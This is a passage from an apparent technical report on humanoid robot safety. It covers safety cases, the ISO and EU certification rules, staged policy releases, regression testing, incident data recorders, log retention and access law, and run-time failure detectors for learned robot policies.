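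| It does not drop a box on anyone | 0.2 | 5,000 boxes carried, none dropped | At 60 boxes an hour, this could still mean 36 drops in 1,000 hours |
| Nothing else injures anyone | 0.1 | Hazard list, reviewed by warehouse staff | Hazards that nobody listed |

The first row shows how the argument turns evidence into a number. Forty falls in 20,000 hours is one per 500 hours. If a worker is close enough to be hit 2% of the time, and one in ten people hit is seriously injured, the rate is

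$$\frac{1}{500} \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 4 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{per hour}.$$

That is 4 per million hours, ten times the allowance, so the company can't release the robot on this evidence. Marking off the floor so that workers come close only 0.2% of the time would reduce the risk to the allowance.

The one in ten is a guess, because there are almost no cases to estimate it from. Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier* says that in July 2026, before the press reported the kick in Xiangyang, makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. The calculation also assumes that the robot is as likely to fall near people as elsewhere, although stepping aside for them may unbalance it. Testers can check this assumption against the test log. If it holds, about one of the 40 falls should have happened with a worker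 close by. If four did, the true risk is probably several times the estimate.

Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. A proof that the arm always stops within 30 centimetres would be a formal guarantee, but only for the brakes, floor and load that the proof assumes. The fall count is statistical evidence. An engineer's observation that the robot seems to slow down near people is empirical evidence, and can't support a rate of one in a million.

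Finally, the safety case lists the conditions that would void it. These might include new policy weights, heavier boxes, different fingertips, a group of visitors in aisle 5, or a sixth fall within 1,000 hours. At the tested rate, six or more falls in a given 1,000 hours would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If any of the listed conditions occurs, the robot goes back behind a fence until someone has fixed the safety case.

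A safety case can also mislead the people who write it, since they usually work for a company that wants the product judged safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the engineers who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe. A robot maker can reduce this danger by paying someone outside the project to look for flaws in the safety case.

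### What the standards require and leave open

| Standard | Covers | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from a robot that moves around |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Service robots outside industry and medicine | Industrial sites |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright | Homes and public places; robots that a person steers |
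| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly road vehicles | How safe is safe enough |

Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fully covers a humanoid in a warehouse. The proposal for the third standard, which the British standards body BSI published, points out that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility and ISO 13482 does not address industrial sites.

Existing standards work best for the parts of a robot that don't learn. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1, a fast arm that works without a fence, had been certified to ISO 10218-1 and to ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems. The company says that all 47 of the arm's safety functions reach performance level d, which means that each has less than a one-in-a-million chance per hour of failing dangerously. The warehouse safety case needs a number like this for its scanner and stop, and engineers can calculate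 it from the failure rates of switches and circuits. No comparable method exists for a learned policy. Stopping safely is also easier for an arm bolted to the floor than for a robot that has to balance and can fall over when it stops.

The draft ISO standard for balancing robots is at an early stage. In June 2026 ISO listed it at stage 30.20, meaning committee members had begun reviewing a first full draft. Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that comments and a vote across all of ISO come next, followed by final approval. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved and aim to publish the standard around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

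One reported proposal would limit how many severe injuries a robot may cause by tipping over per million operating hours. ISO's public summary contains no such limit, and the committee could still adopt, change or reject one. A maker would struggle to prove compliance by counting injuries. Figure's robots, for example, ran for 1,250 hours at a BMW plant, according to the unofficial website Humanoid Liability. Even if they hurt nobody, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2,400 injuries per million hours. The maker would instead have to estimate the injury rate from fall rates and distances, as in the example above, and defend each assumption.

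The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not have covered the shows in Xiangyang, Chengdu or Urumqi. ISO 13482 covers those settings, but its revision was still unpublished in spring 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2024). In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather argues that existing standards overlook dynamic stability and untrained users. Prather, who led a study group on humanoids at the engineers' association IEEE, told The Robot Report that the group's recommendations still have to be turned into standards, test protocols and routes to certification. China's industry ministry has proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) describes rules on privacy, accountability and emotional dependence, but no tests of falls or force.

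UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires the maker to write a safety case, have an independent assessor examine it, and take measurements in service that would reveal if a claim had become false. The standard includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes, which help the assessor notice what the maker left out. Because it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test, it can be used for a learned policy, but it also allows a maker to set itself an easy target. The assessor checks whether the evidence supports the claim, while customers or regulators have to judge whether the claimed level of safety is high enough.

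### Who must certify a robot in Europe

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The manufacturer must ensure that the robot meets the law's health and safety requirements, document how, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. A company that builds robots for its own use has the same duties. A humanoid that lacks only the software for its intended application already counts as machinery, so its maker has these duties even if another firm supplies the policy.

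Most makers are allowed to carry out the assessment themselves. Parltrack, a site that follows European legislation, lists six categories that need an independent assessment. Two of them cover safety components and machines with embedded systems that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function. Whether a humanoid needs outside certification therefore depends on what its neural networks do.

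| Design | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A learned policy moves the arms, and a conventional scanner stops them | Probably the maker alone |
| A network that keeps learning in service decides when to stop | An independent body |
| A network frozen after training decides when to stop | Unclear |
| A learned controller keeps the robot upright | Depends partly on whether balancing counts as a safety function |

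The third row is unclear because the law doesn't define "self-evolving", as the consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) explains. Most networks in use learn during training and then stay fixed. If the term excludes them, a company could sell a humanoid without any outsider checking the network that decides when the robot stops for a person.

Authorities may also have trouble inspecting a learned policy. They can demand source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance, but the European Union defines source code as software that humans can understand, and the weights of a neural network hardly fit that definition. Inspectors would have to rely on the maker's test results, which makes the quality of those tests even more important.

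A 2026 amendment obliges the European Commission to add AI-specific requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Makers can't wait for the matching standards before they assess risks. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until then they must work from current technical standards and take the state of science into account. DIN, the German standards body, plans to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard. Even if ISO keeps to its schedule, makers of humanoids will have to work without that standard for the regulation's first 16 months.

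Some robots used near the public may fall outside these rules. The law excludes equipment made specifically for amusement parks, although this exclusion probably doesn't cover a general-purpose humanoid rented to dance in one. A company may also display a non-compliant robot at a trade fair if a sign makes clear that it does not comply, but visitors must have adequate protection during demonstrations.

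### Releasing a policy to a few robots first

Even a good safety case contains guesses, and a staged release lets a company check them while few people are exposed to the new policy. The company first runs the policy on a few robots and widens its use only if conditions set in advance are met. Here is a possible plan for an invented fleet of 2,000 warehouse humanoids, each working 16 hours a day.

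| Stage | Robots | Where | Robot-hours before the next stage | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Fenced area with dummies | 1,000 | 21 |
| 2 | 20 | One warehouse with trained staff | 10,000 | 31 |
| 3 | 200 | Ten warehouses | 100,000 | 31 |
| 4 | 2,000 | All customers | No fixed end | No fixed end |

Suppose the policy has a fault that tests with dummies don't reveal, and it seriously injures someone once per 20,000 hours. The policy has a 61% chance of getting through the second stage without an injury, but less than a 1% chance of getting through the third. If the company takes ten days after the first injury to recognize the fault and stop using the policy, a release to all 2,000 robots at once would injure about 17 people. Stopping in the third stage would limit this to two or three.

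Waiting for a serious injury is still a poor plan. The expansion should also stop if

- anyone needs medical treatment
- a safety stop fails once, even with nobody nearby
- a robot leaves its permitted area and nobody can explain why within a day
- near misses are clearly more frequent than on robots that still run the old policy.

The last condition requires keeping some robots at each site on the old version. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a rise in near misses came from the new policy or from other changes at the site, such as the rush before Christmas.

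The company also has to decide who can stop a release. The head of safety should be able to halt the expansion without asking the manager whose bonus depends on the shipping date, and the warehouse operator should be able to refuse a version. Either could stop the release alone, but both would have to agree to resume it.

Going back to the previous policy may take more than loading an old file, because the old weights may work only with the old camera settings or the old fingertips. The company therefore has to keep the matching software and calibration with the weights. The robot should swap versions only while it is in a safe state with empty hands. If the new version fixed a security flaw, returning to the old one brings the flaw back. The three robots in the fenced area are good for rehearsing the switch, followed by a short test, before anybody needs to do it in a hurry.

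Agility is a rough real-world example of staging deployment by location. It began in controlled workplaces and is targeting early 2027 for robots that can work close to people, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. The company had a first prototype of that system in its laboratory when it gave the date.

### Testing again after every update

A learned policy uses one set of weights for many tasks, so every update needs regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether something that worked has broken. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise warns against assuming that evidence remains valid after a material change.

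This quickly becomes expensive on real robots. By the formula for comparing two policies, detecting a fall in success rate from 98% to 90% takes about 137 trials per version. A robot with 40 skills would need 5,480 trials of the new version, even if the old results can be reused. At ten minutes each, these would take 913 hours and cost about $55,000 per update, if a robot and technician together cost $60 an hour. Six robots working 16 hours a day would need nearly ten days, so a company that updates its policy every week could not finish testing one version before the next was due. With 40 separate comparisons, about one skill per update will also appear to have got worse by chance, and somebody has to run more trials to check whether it really has.

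A cheaper plan would run all 40 skills in simulation, replay recorded camera images through the new weights to check for changed commands, and test only the ten most dangerous skills on hardware. This would cut robot time to about 228 hours and the cost to $14,000. The company could also combine four weekly updates into one monthly release. However, replaying recorded images wouldn't reveal a change that matters only when the robot touches a wet box.

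Some layers can stay the same when the policy changes. If the person scanner, the speed and force limits and the emergency stop run on separate hardware with unchanged software, their certificates and test results remain useful. Engineers only have to check that the assumptions behind them still hold under the new policy. For example, a stopping distance measured with the arm folded may be too short if the robot now carries boxes at full reach. A learned balance controller can be treated the same way only if nobody retrains it. In a layered design like Figure's, a company could freeze the network that drives the joints and update only the layers above it, though the updated layers might then command movements that the frozen network has never been tested on.

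European law might not require anyone to repeat these tests. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" becomes responsible as a manufacturer, but a change counts as one only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. The change must also create or increase a risk in a way that calls for new protective measures. A manufacturer that announces regular policy updates has arguably planned them all. It must still keep its products in conformity, but it can largely choose which regression tests to run.

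### What Waymo can show and a robot maker cannot yet

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published its method for assessing safety and its results. Its paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) makes the absence of unreasonable risk the top claim. The supporting argument covers hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. Before a release, the company predicts how safe the cars will be and decides whether this is acceptable. It then compares the prediction with what happens on the road, which also tests the prediction method.

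*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) covers the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer with suspected serious injuries or worse. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, but American regulators publish the crash reports, so outsiders can check much of it. The human crash rates are less certain, because people don't report every minor crash and the researchers have to estimate the missing ones.

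Even 56.7 million miles are too few to estimate a death rate reliably. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect fewer than one over this distance. The miles also come from many software versions, so the crash rate reflects how well Waymo's process for developing and releasing software has worked. It is evidence about the next version only if Waymo keeps testing new versions as carefully.

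A road vehicle is easier to judge than a humanoid because it drives on mapped streets under traffic laws, its mileage is easy to measure, and there are decades of human crash records to compare it with. Warehouses record injuries too, but many are back strains suffered by the person doing the lifting. The fair comparison for a humanoid is how often a worker carrying boxes injures somebody else, and published injury statistics rarely isolate that. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that general-purpose robots face open-ended instructions, varied objects and changing contact, and may have no response that is safe in every situation.

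A robot maker could still copy much of this. It could declare a narrow operating domain and fix its release criteria before seeing the results. It could publish how many hours its robots have run, how many of those were near people, and every injury, with the policy version and a description of what happened. To get a baseline, it could watch human workers do the same job in the same aisles for a few thousand hours and count collisions, dropped boxes and near misses. Serious injuries would be too rare to compare, but near misses might be common enough.

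### What certification costs a small maker

Heavy certification can make robots less safe by delaying fixes. If every change needs months of outside approval, a company that finds a dangerous behaviour in its policy may leave it in place until the next planned certification. Heavy certification also favours large firms, which can spread the cost over more robots. The $55,000 regression test costs $5.50 per robot for a maker with 10,000 in service, and $2,750 for one with 20. FutureParty's *Humanoid Robots Get Kill Switches* reports that meetings on humanoid standards at the trade association A3 have been contentious, with some members putting safety above all else and others fearing that strict rules will stifle innovation.

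Staged approval resolves much of the first complaint. A regulator or customer can approve the fixed safety layers, the operating domain and the release procedure once, then let the company change the policy within those limits. The company can then install a fix on three robots immediately and on the rest as evidence accumulates. If the old policy is dangerous, the company can restrict or pause the other robots while it tests the new one.

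It answers the second complaint only in part. A small maker can start with three robots and a fence, but with a fleet of 20 it would need about ten months to collect the 100,000 hours that the third stage of the example requires, while its larger rival would need one. A regulator could accept less evidence from a small fleet because it exposes fewer people. But a worker beside one of those 20 robots faces the same risk per hour as a worker beside one of 2,000, and could be hurt by a fault that the missing hours might have revealed. Small makers that use the same robot body and policy could pool their hours, provided they record them in the same way and are willing to show their failures to competitors.

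## Recording what the robot did

Small makers can pool their operating hours only if their robots record the same things in the same way. Investigators also need those records to distinguish between failures that look the same to a witness. In the earlier warehouse example, a humanoid opened its hand too early and dropped a crate on a delivery driver's foot. The policy may have commanded the hand to open, other software may have garbled the command, or a cable in the finger may have snapped.

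### The records that tell causes apart

| What the robot records | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Camera images, joint positions, forces, distance readings | What could the robot sense? |
| The instruction, and whether a policy, a script or a person with a remote was in control | Who or what told it to move? |
| The action chunk that the policy computed | What did the policy propose? |
| The safety layer's output and the rule it applied | Did the safety layer pass, change or block the proposal? |
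| Motor commands, measured movement, currents, temperatures | Did the joints follow the command? |
| Stops and corrections by people | Who stepped in, and when? |
| Versions of weights, software and calibration, and serial numbers of parts | What exactly was running, and on which hardware? |
| A time from one shared clock on every entry | In what order did it happen? |

An investigator finds the fault by comparing neighbouring entries. If the policy's action chunk opens the hand, the drop was a behavioural failure. If the chunk keeps the hand closed but the motor command opens it, the error arose in the software between them. If the command keeps the hand closed but the hand opens anyway, the hardware failed. If the hand stayed closed, the crate slipped, and the parts list may show that somebody had just changed the fingertip rubber.

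Recording what was controlling the robot takes almost no storage. Such a record would have shown whether a script, a learned policy or a remote operator was moving the robot during the kick in Urumqi. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording every transfer of control, including the information it was based on and whether the recipient took over. It also recommends logging events that hurt nobody, such as unexpected stops, repeated retries and tasks that succeeded unsafely.

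The shared clock matters because a robot's cameras and motors may each have their own clock. If a camera's clock is off by 50 milliseconds and the arm is moving at one metre a second, the investigator will misplace the hand by five centimetres, which is enough to make a near miss look like a hit.

### 126 gigabytes a day

Suppose a humanoid has three cameras, each producing compressed video at 5 megabits a second. It also has 40 joints, each reporting four 4-byte values (position, speed, current and temperature) 500 times a second. The data rates are

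$$\frac{3 \times 5}{8} = 1.875\ \text{MB/s of video}, \qquad 40 \times 4 \times 4 \times 500 = 320{,}000\ \text{bytes/s} = 0.32\ \text{MB/s of joint data}.$$

Together they make about 7.9 gigabytes an hour, or 126 gigabytes in a 16-hour day. A one-terabyte disk holds nearly eight days of this, so storing the data on the robot is practical. Sending it elsewhere is harder, because one day's recording takes 14 hours to upload at 20 megabits a second, and a fleet of 2,000 robots would produce about 250 terabytes a day.

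A rolling buffer avoids most of the uploading. The robot records continuously and overwrites its oldest data. When a trigger fires, the robot copies the preceding five minutes and the following minute to protected storage. Each save takes about 0.8 gigabytes, so 20 saves a day take about 16 gigabytes.

The choice of trigger decides which incidents survive. Suppose the robot saves its buffer only when it registers a jolt in the arm.

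| Event | Does the jolt trigger save it? | What would save it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits somebody hard | Yes | |
| The hand drops a crate on a foot | Probably not, because the arm only becomes lighter | A sudden loss of load away from the belt |
| The arm swings through a space where a worker often stands | No | A departure from the planned path |
| The robot slowly pins somebody against a shelf | Not if the force stays below the threshold | Contact that lasts too long |
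| The robot loses power | Not if the recorder stops too | A recorder with its own battery |
| A worker reports a bruise the next morning | Not if the contact was gentle | A buffer longer than a day |

If a robot relies on a person detector to trigger saves and the detector misses somebody, the robot may hit that person and also fail to save the recording. Making triggers very sensitive doesn't solve this, because 160 six-minute saves would fill the whole working day.

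A better plan is to keep joint data longer than video, because it takes up less space. The one-terabyte disk has room for 30 days of joint data and four days of video. If the worker waits two weeks to report the bruise, the investigator can still see how the arm moved, though not who was standing there. A button on the robot would also let anybody nearby save the last few minutes of data, including after a near miss that no sensor registered.

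### Running the policy again

With a good log, engineers can check the robot's computation by feeding the recorded images and joint readings into the same weights and comparing the result with the recorded action chunk. To find out what would have happened if the robot had moved differently, they need a simulator or a real robot, because every new movement changes what the cameras see.

Even the simple check can fail if the log lacks the random numbers the policy used to generate the motion. A policy that uses diffusion or flow matching to plan a chunk of 25 actions for 40 joints starts from 1,000 random numbers, or about 4 kilobytes. At two chunks a second, saving them all takes only 29 megabytes an hour. Engineers often save just the seed, a starting value from which the computer generates the random numbers. But a later software version may generate different numbers from the same seed,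 so saving the numbers themselves is safer.

The log contains compressed video, but the policy used uncompressed images, and small differences between the two may change a borderline decision. If the policy shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels, saving its exact inputs from three cameras twice a second takes about 3.3 gigabytes an hour, roughly half as much as the video.

The log needs to show when each camera took its picture, when each computation started and finished, and which actions from which chunk the robot executed. The robot is still carrying out one chunk while the policy computes the next, and a slow computation can make the new chunk arrive late. Without this information, engineers may reproduce the chunk perfectly and still not know why the hand opened when it did.

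Investigators also need the old weights to replay what the robot did. A model with 3 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 6 gigabytes, so a company that releases a version every week can keep five years of them in 1.6 terabytes. Each log entry should include a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Replaying on the same type of chip helps, because different chips can round numbers differently. A replay can't reproduce a mechanical fault such as a worn cable in the robot's hand, so somebody has to keep the broken hand as evidence.

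If the replay works, the engineers can estimate whether the robot will repeat its mistake by drawing 1,000 new sets of random numbers for the moment before the drop. If the hand opens in 300 of the results, the warehouse should stop its other robots before they lift another crate. If it opens in only one, the drop was rare for that scene, but a robot that moves 60 crates an hour for 16 hours would still drop about one a day if every crate carried the same risk.

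### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders log more than 1,000 parameters, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). These recorders run continuously and typically keep at least the last 25 hours of data. A car's recorder is usually triggered by a sudden change in speed or an airbag, and saves only a few seconds around the crash. It can therefore miss a collision with a pedestrian, because the impact barely slows the car. A recorder triggered by a jolt would have the same weakness on a heavy robot, which is a good reason for robots to record continuously, as aircraft do.

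Neither kind of recorder was designed to replay a neural network. An investigator who knows an autopilot's settings and inputs can look up what its program does with them. For a learned policy, the investigator also needs the weights and the random numbers the policy used. Even an exact replay shows only what the network computed and doesn't explain why it did so.

### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Marina Jirotka of Oxford University proposed a flight recorder for robots. They called it an ethical black box because they considered it irresponsible to deploy social robots, which interact directly with people, without one. In *the infrastructure of life 2*, Winfield (2017) argued that it should be illegal to operate any autonomous system without such a recorder.

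The 2022 draft by Winfield and colleagues turns the idea into a file format. One header names the robot, its maker and a responsible person. The records that follow can hold motor commands and actual positions, sensor readings, camera frames, sound, users' commands, and a code and a reason for each decision. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest records. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't disturb the robot.

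The suggested default is one motor reading every two seconds and one camera frame every ten. That may be enough for a slow wheeled robot, but a humanoid's kick could begin and end between two readings. A maker can easily raise those rates. Other gaps would require changes to the format:

- Apart from the time and a checksum, every field in the operating records is optional.
- There is no dedicated field for the version of a learned model. Makers can use a free field, but then investigators have to know where each maker put it.
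- The checksum reveals accidental damage, but anybody who alters a record on purpose can calculate a new one.

The draft's sample log also contains an apparent misprint that shows why accurate timestamps matter. The user's command to run again has the same timestamp as the command to halt, although it comes eight records later. An investigator who sorted the log by time would conclude that the user gave both commands at once.

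*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident used to test a recorder. A volunteer played a warehouse worker wearing a powered upper-body exoskeleton. The worker scuffled with a colleague, who fell and hurt his back. Later, the worker continued lifting boxes without a supervisor until one fell on his face. Two investigators who didn't know the script interviewed the people involved and examined the recorder's data, which consisted of 12 values captured once a second.

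A fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log. The remaining data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that the worker hadn't pushed his colleague, but the investigators had little confidence in this without the missing readings. They were much more confident that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, because all the values had dropped to zero. The script did include a power cut, but a broken recorder could have produced the same zeros. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend a heartbeat, a regular log entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working.

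The investigators found the data hard to interpret and asked for a tool that could plot or replay them. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions, but they warned that a log can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened. One staged accident can't show how well recorders work in general. But if 12 values a second were hard to read, the log from the humanoid in the storage example, with 80,000 joint values a second, would be unreadable without good software.

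### What IEEE 7001 asks for

The transparency standard IEEE 7001 grades how much information a system provides to five groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft version in *IEEE P7001*. For accident investigators, its level 1 requires a device that records the robot's surroundings and can play the recording back. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, users' commands and motor outputs. Level 3 adds high-level decisions and requires a standard format, level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for viewing the log.

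A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for any one group. For users, level 1 is a manual, so a robot with a manual and no recorder could comply. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading. A buyer should ask what level the system reaches for accident investigators.

Level 4 is difficult for a learned policy because it outputs movements without reasons. A system with a separate reasoning model can log the text that model writes, but experiments by Guo and colleagues showed that a system can give a correct answer and still make a wrong movement. A better test is to change the recorded input and run the policy again. If engineers remove the driver from the image and the policy no longer opens the hand, the driver's presence probably contributed to the drop.

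Makers publish little about what their humanoids record, so outsiders can't tell which level of logging the robots reach. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues wrote that many robots lacked even a level 2 log, although building one would not be technically difficult. Developers do record camera images and joint readings for training, but mostly from successful demonstrations. A company that saves only those would discard the runs an investigator needs. Public accounts of the kicks in Xiangyang and Urumqi rely on witnesses, officials and video rather than the robots' own logs.

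### How long the law requires logs to last

In the Machinery Regulation, the European Union sets two retention periods. The AI Act sets a third.

| Rule | What the log must contain | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, all machines | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Machinery Regulation, machines with "self-evolving" behaviour | Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | One year |
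| AI Act, high-risk systems | Events that the system logs automatically | Six months |

The data required by the one-year rule might not cover the dropped crate. If a conventional scanner performs the safety function and the policy only moves the arms, the required data concern the scanner. The incident did not call for the scanner to act, so a complete log could contain nothing about the hand. As with certification, it is also unclear whether the rule applies to a network that stops learning before sale. Another provision requires every machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of any change to that software. This should help an investigator establish which version of the policy was running, if the policy counts as such software.

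The six-month rule applies to providers of high-risk AI systems under the European Union's *Article 19*. The European Union (2024) places a similar six-month duty on deployers, the organizations that use these systems. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control. If a robot sends all its logs to its maker and leaves no copy on site, the warehouse using it may have no logs that it is required to keep.

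Since the 2026 amendment, this rule no longer applies directly to most robots. Before the amendment, an AI system that served as a safety component in a machine could fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organization that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains that the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission has not yet added the corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, so nobody knows yet whether the six-month minimum will return in the same form.

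The AI Act can still cover a robot because of what people use it for. From 2 December 2027, the Act's logging duty applies to the uses it lists as high-risk, including monitoring and evaluating workers. A humanoid that evaluates staff would then need six months of logs, while one that only carries boxes might not.

Six months can also be too short a time to keep logs. The girl in Xiangyang was injured more than nine months before the press reported it. The logs would have been gone by then if the robot had kept them for only six months, but not if it had kept them for a year.

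### Who may read the log

The Machinery Regulation allows the required records to be used only to show a national authority that the machine complies, and the authority must give reasons for its request. Neither the injured driver nor the warehouse has a right under the regulation to see them, even though the warehouse has to decide whether to keep its other robots running.

If the maker holds the only copy, the company that may be liable for the accident also controls the evidence. It could withhold the log, hand over selected parts or alter it. Even if it is honest, the driver cannot check. The operator has a conflict of interest too, because the log might show that the warehouse let visitors into the robot's aisle. When the policy runs on cloud servers, as Gemini Robotics 2.5 does, the developer may hold the record of what the policy proposed while another company holds the motor data.

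Giving the operator and the maker a copy of the log each makes it harder for either to hide something. If the logs are too large to copy, the robot can send a cryptographic hash of each hour's log to an outside party. If anybody later changes the log, it will no longer match the hash. The hash doesn't help if the maker deletes the log or never recorded the relevant data. Courts can put some pressure on makers to record and keep this data. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

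Recording is harder to justify in a home. A buffer that helps explain a fall also contains four days of family life, including visitors who never agreed to be recorded. Perlo and colleagues note that a robot can observe much more than a fixed camera or microphone because it moves around, and that its recordings may be used as training data without the informed consent of the people in them. Blurring faces protects people but can make a replay inaccurate, because the policy acted on the original images.

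Winfield and colleagues give the example of a hospital cleaning robot that logs its high-level decisions but no personal data. This works for a machine with a few simple behaviours, but investigators would need images to properly examine an incident involving a humanoid that handles knives. Its maker could store the images encrypted on the robot, delete them after a day or two, and keep only the joint data for longer. Opening a saved clip could require two keys, one held by the household and one by an independent body. The maker would then have to ask both before using the clip for training. Investigators would also need a way to override the household's refusal, for example by court order, in case the robot injures a guest and the owner doesn't want anyone to see the video.

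## Handling an incident from the first stop to the return to service

In the first minutes after a robot hits somebody, people have to stop the machine and get the injured person away from it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends this order: stabilize the situation and protect people, preserve evidence, find the technical and organizational causes, correct them, and validate the correction before the robot returns to service. The table splits these into smaller steps and adds the decisions about severity and the rest of the fleet.

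| Step | Choices | Usual mistake | Its sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Automatic monitor, staff, or both | Relying on an alarm that staff have learned to ignore | People silence it without looking at the robot |
| Stop | Slow down, controlled stop, power cut | Cutting the power in every case | Nobody has timed a stop on a walking, loaded robot |
| Protect people | Clear the area, treat, free a trapped person | Helping while the robot can still move or fall | Helpers stand closer than the robot's height |
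| Preserve evidence | Which data, parts and accounts to keep | Restarting the robot to see if it works | The log shows a start-up minutes after the incident |
| Grade severity | By actual harm or by plausible harm | Looking only at the injury | No near miss ever gets a high grade |
| Decide about the fleet | Continue, restrict, halt | Waiting for a second event | Two sites report the same movement |
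| Find causes | How far back to look | Stopping at the last part that went wrong | Every report ends in "policy error" or "operator error" |
| Correct | Weights, safety layer, site, procedure | Retraining by default | Floor plans and shift rules never change |
| Test the correction | Same case, similar cases, other skills | Testing on the case used for retraining | Nobody ran the old policy on the same test |
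| Return to service | All at once or in stages | Resuming because the planned date has come | Nobody signed the decision |

### How a failure detector sets its threshold

Staff will notice a robot that kicks someone, but probably not one whose grip has started to slip. A run-time failure detector is a program that watches the policy at work and raises an alarm when a run stops looking like a successful one. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes the usual set-up. The detector turns everything the robot has observed and done up to time $t$, written $\tau_t$, into a score $s$ that rises as the run departs from successful ones. The alarm sounds at the first moment the score passes a threshold $\delta$:

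$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}.$$

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. *Progress Probes* therefore evaluates a threshold by the share of successful runs that set off the alarm and the average time before it sounds in failed runs, with a weight that sets their relative importance.

Researchers compute the score in several ways. Some draw several action chunks from the policy for the same image and measure how much the chunks differ. This method misses a failure when the policy proposes the same bad movement every time. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) compares detectors of this kind with one that predicts what should happen next and scores the error in its prediction. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on detectors that read the policy's internal activity.

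The surgical-robot team used 19 successful runs per task and set its threshold at the highest score in any of them. If a new successful run resembles the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to contain the top score, so the new one has a 1-in-20 (5%) chance of causing a false alarm. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction, and its main advantage is that it needs no recordings of failures. But the 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the team could have collected. About 14% of those sets would give a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 10%.

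A single threshold is also crude because scores can rise during normal work, such as when the hand first touches a crate. *FailureSpot* (2026) and *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) let the threshold vary during a run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* omits the correction for a small number of calibration runs, so it treats its stated error rate as approximate.

All of this assumes that the robot works under the conditions in which the team calibrated the detector. A detector calibrated on successful runs in a bright laboratory may treat every run in a dim aisle as a failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) set every threshold so that about one calibration run in ten would exceed it. If scores are higher in the dim aisle than during calibration, such a threshold will flag more than one successful run in ten. *SAFECAST* includes deliberately altered scenes in training and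 calibration to reduce this problem.

Published detection rates also need careful reading, because papers count alarms differently. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failure as detected if the alarm sounds at any point in a failed run, even after the harm is done or, by luck, before anything has gone wrong. The surgical-robot team counted only alarms at or after the start of the failure, which excludes the lucky ones but keeps the late ones. *FailureSpot* marks when each failure began and compares that time with the time of the alarm.

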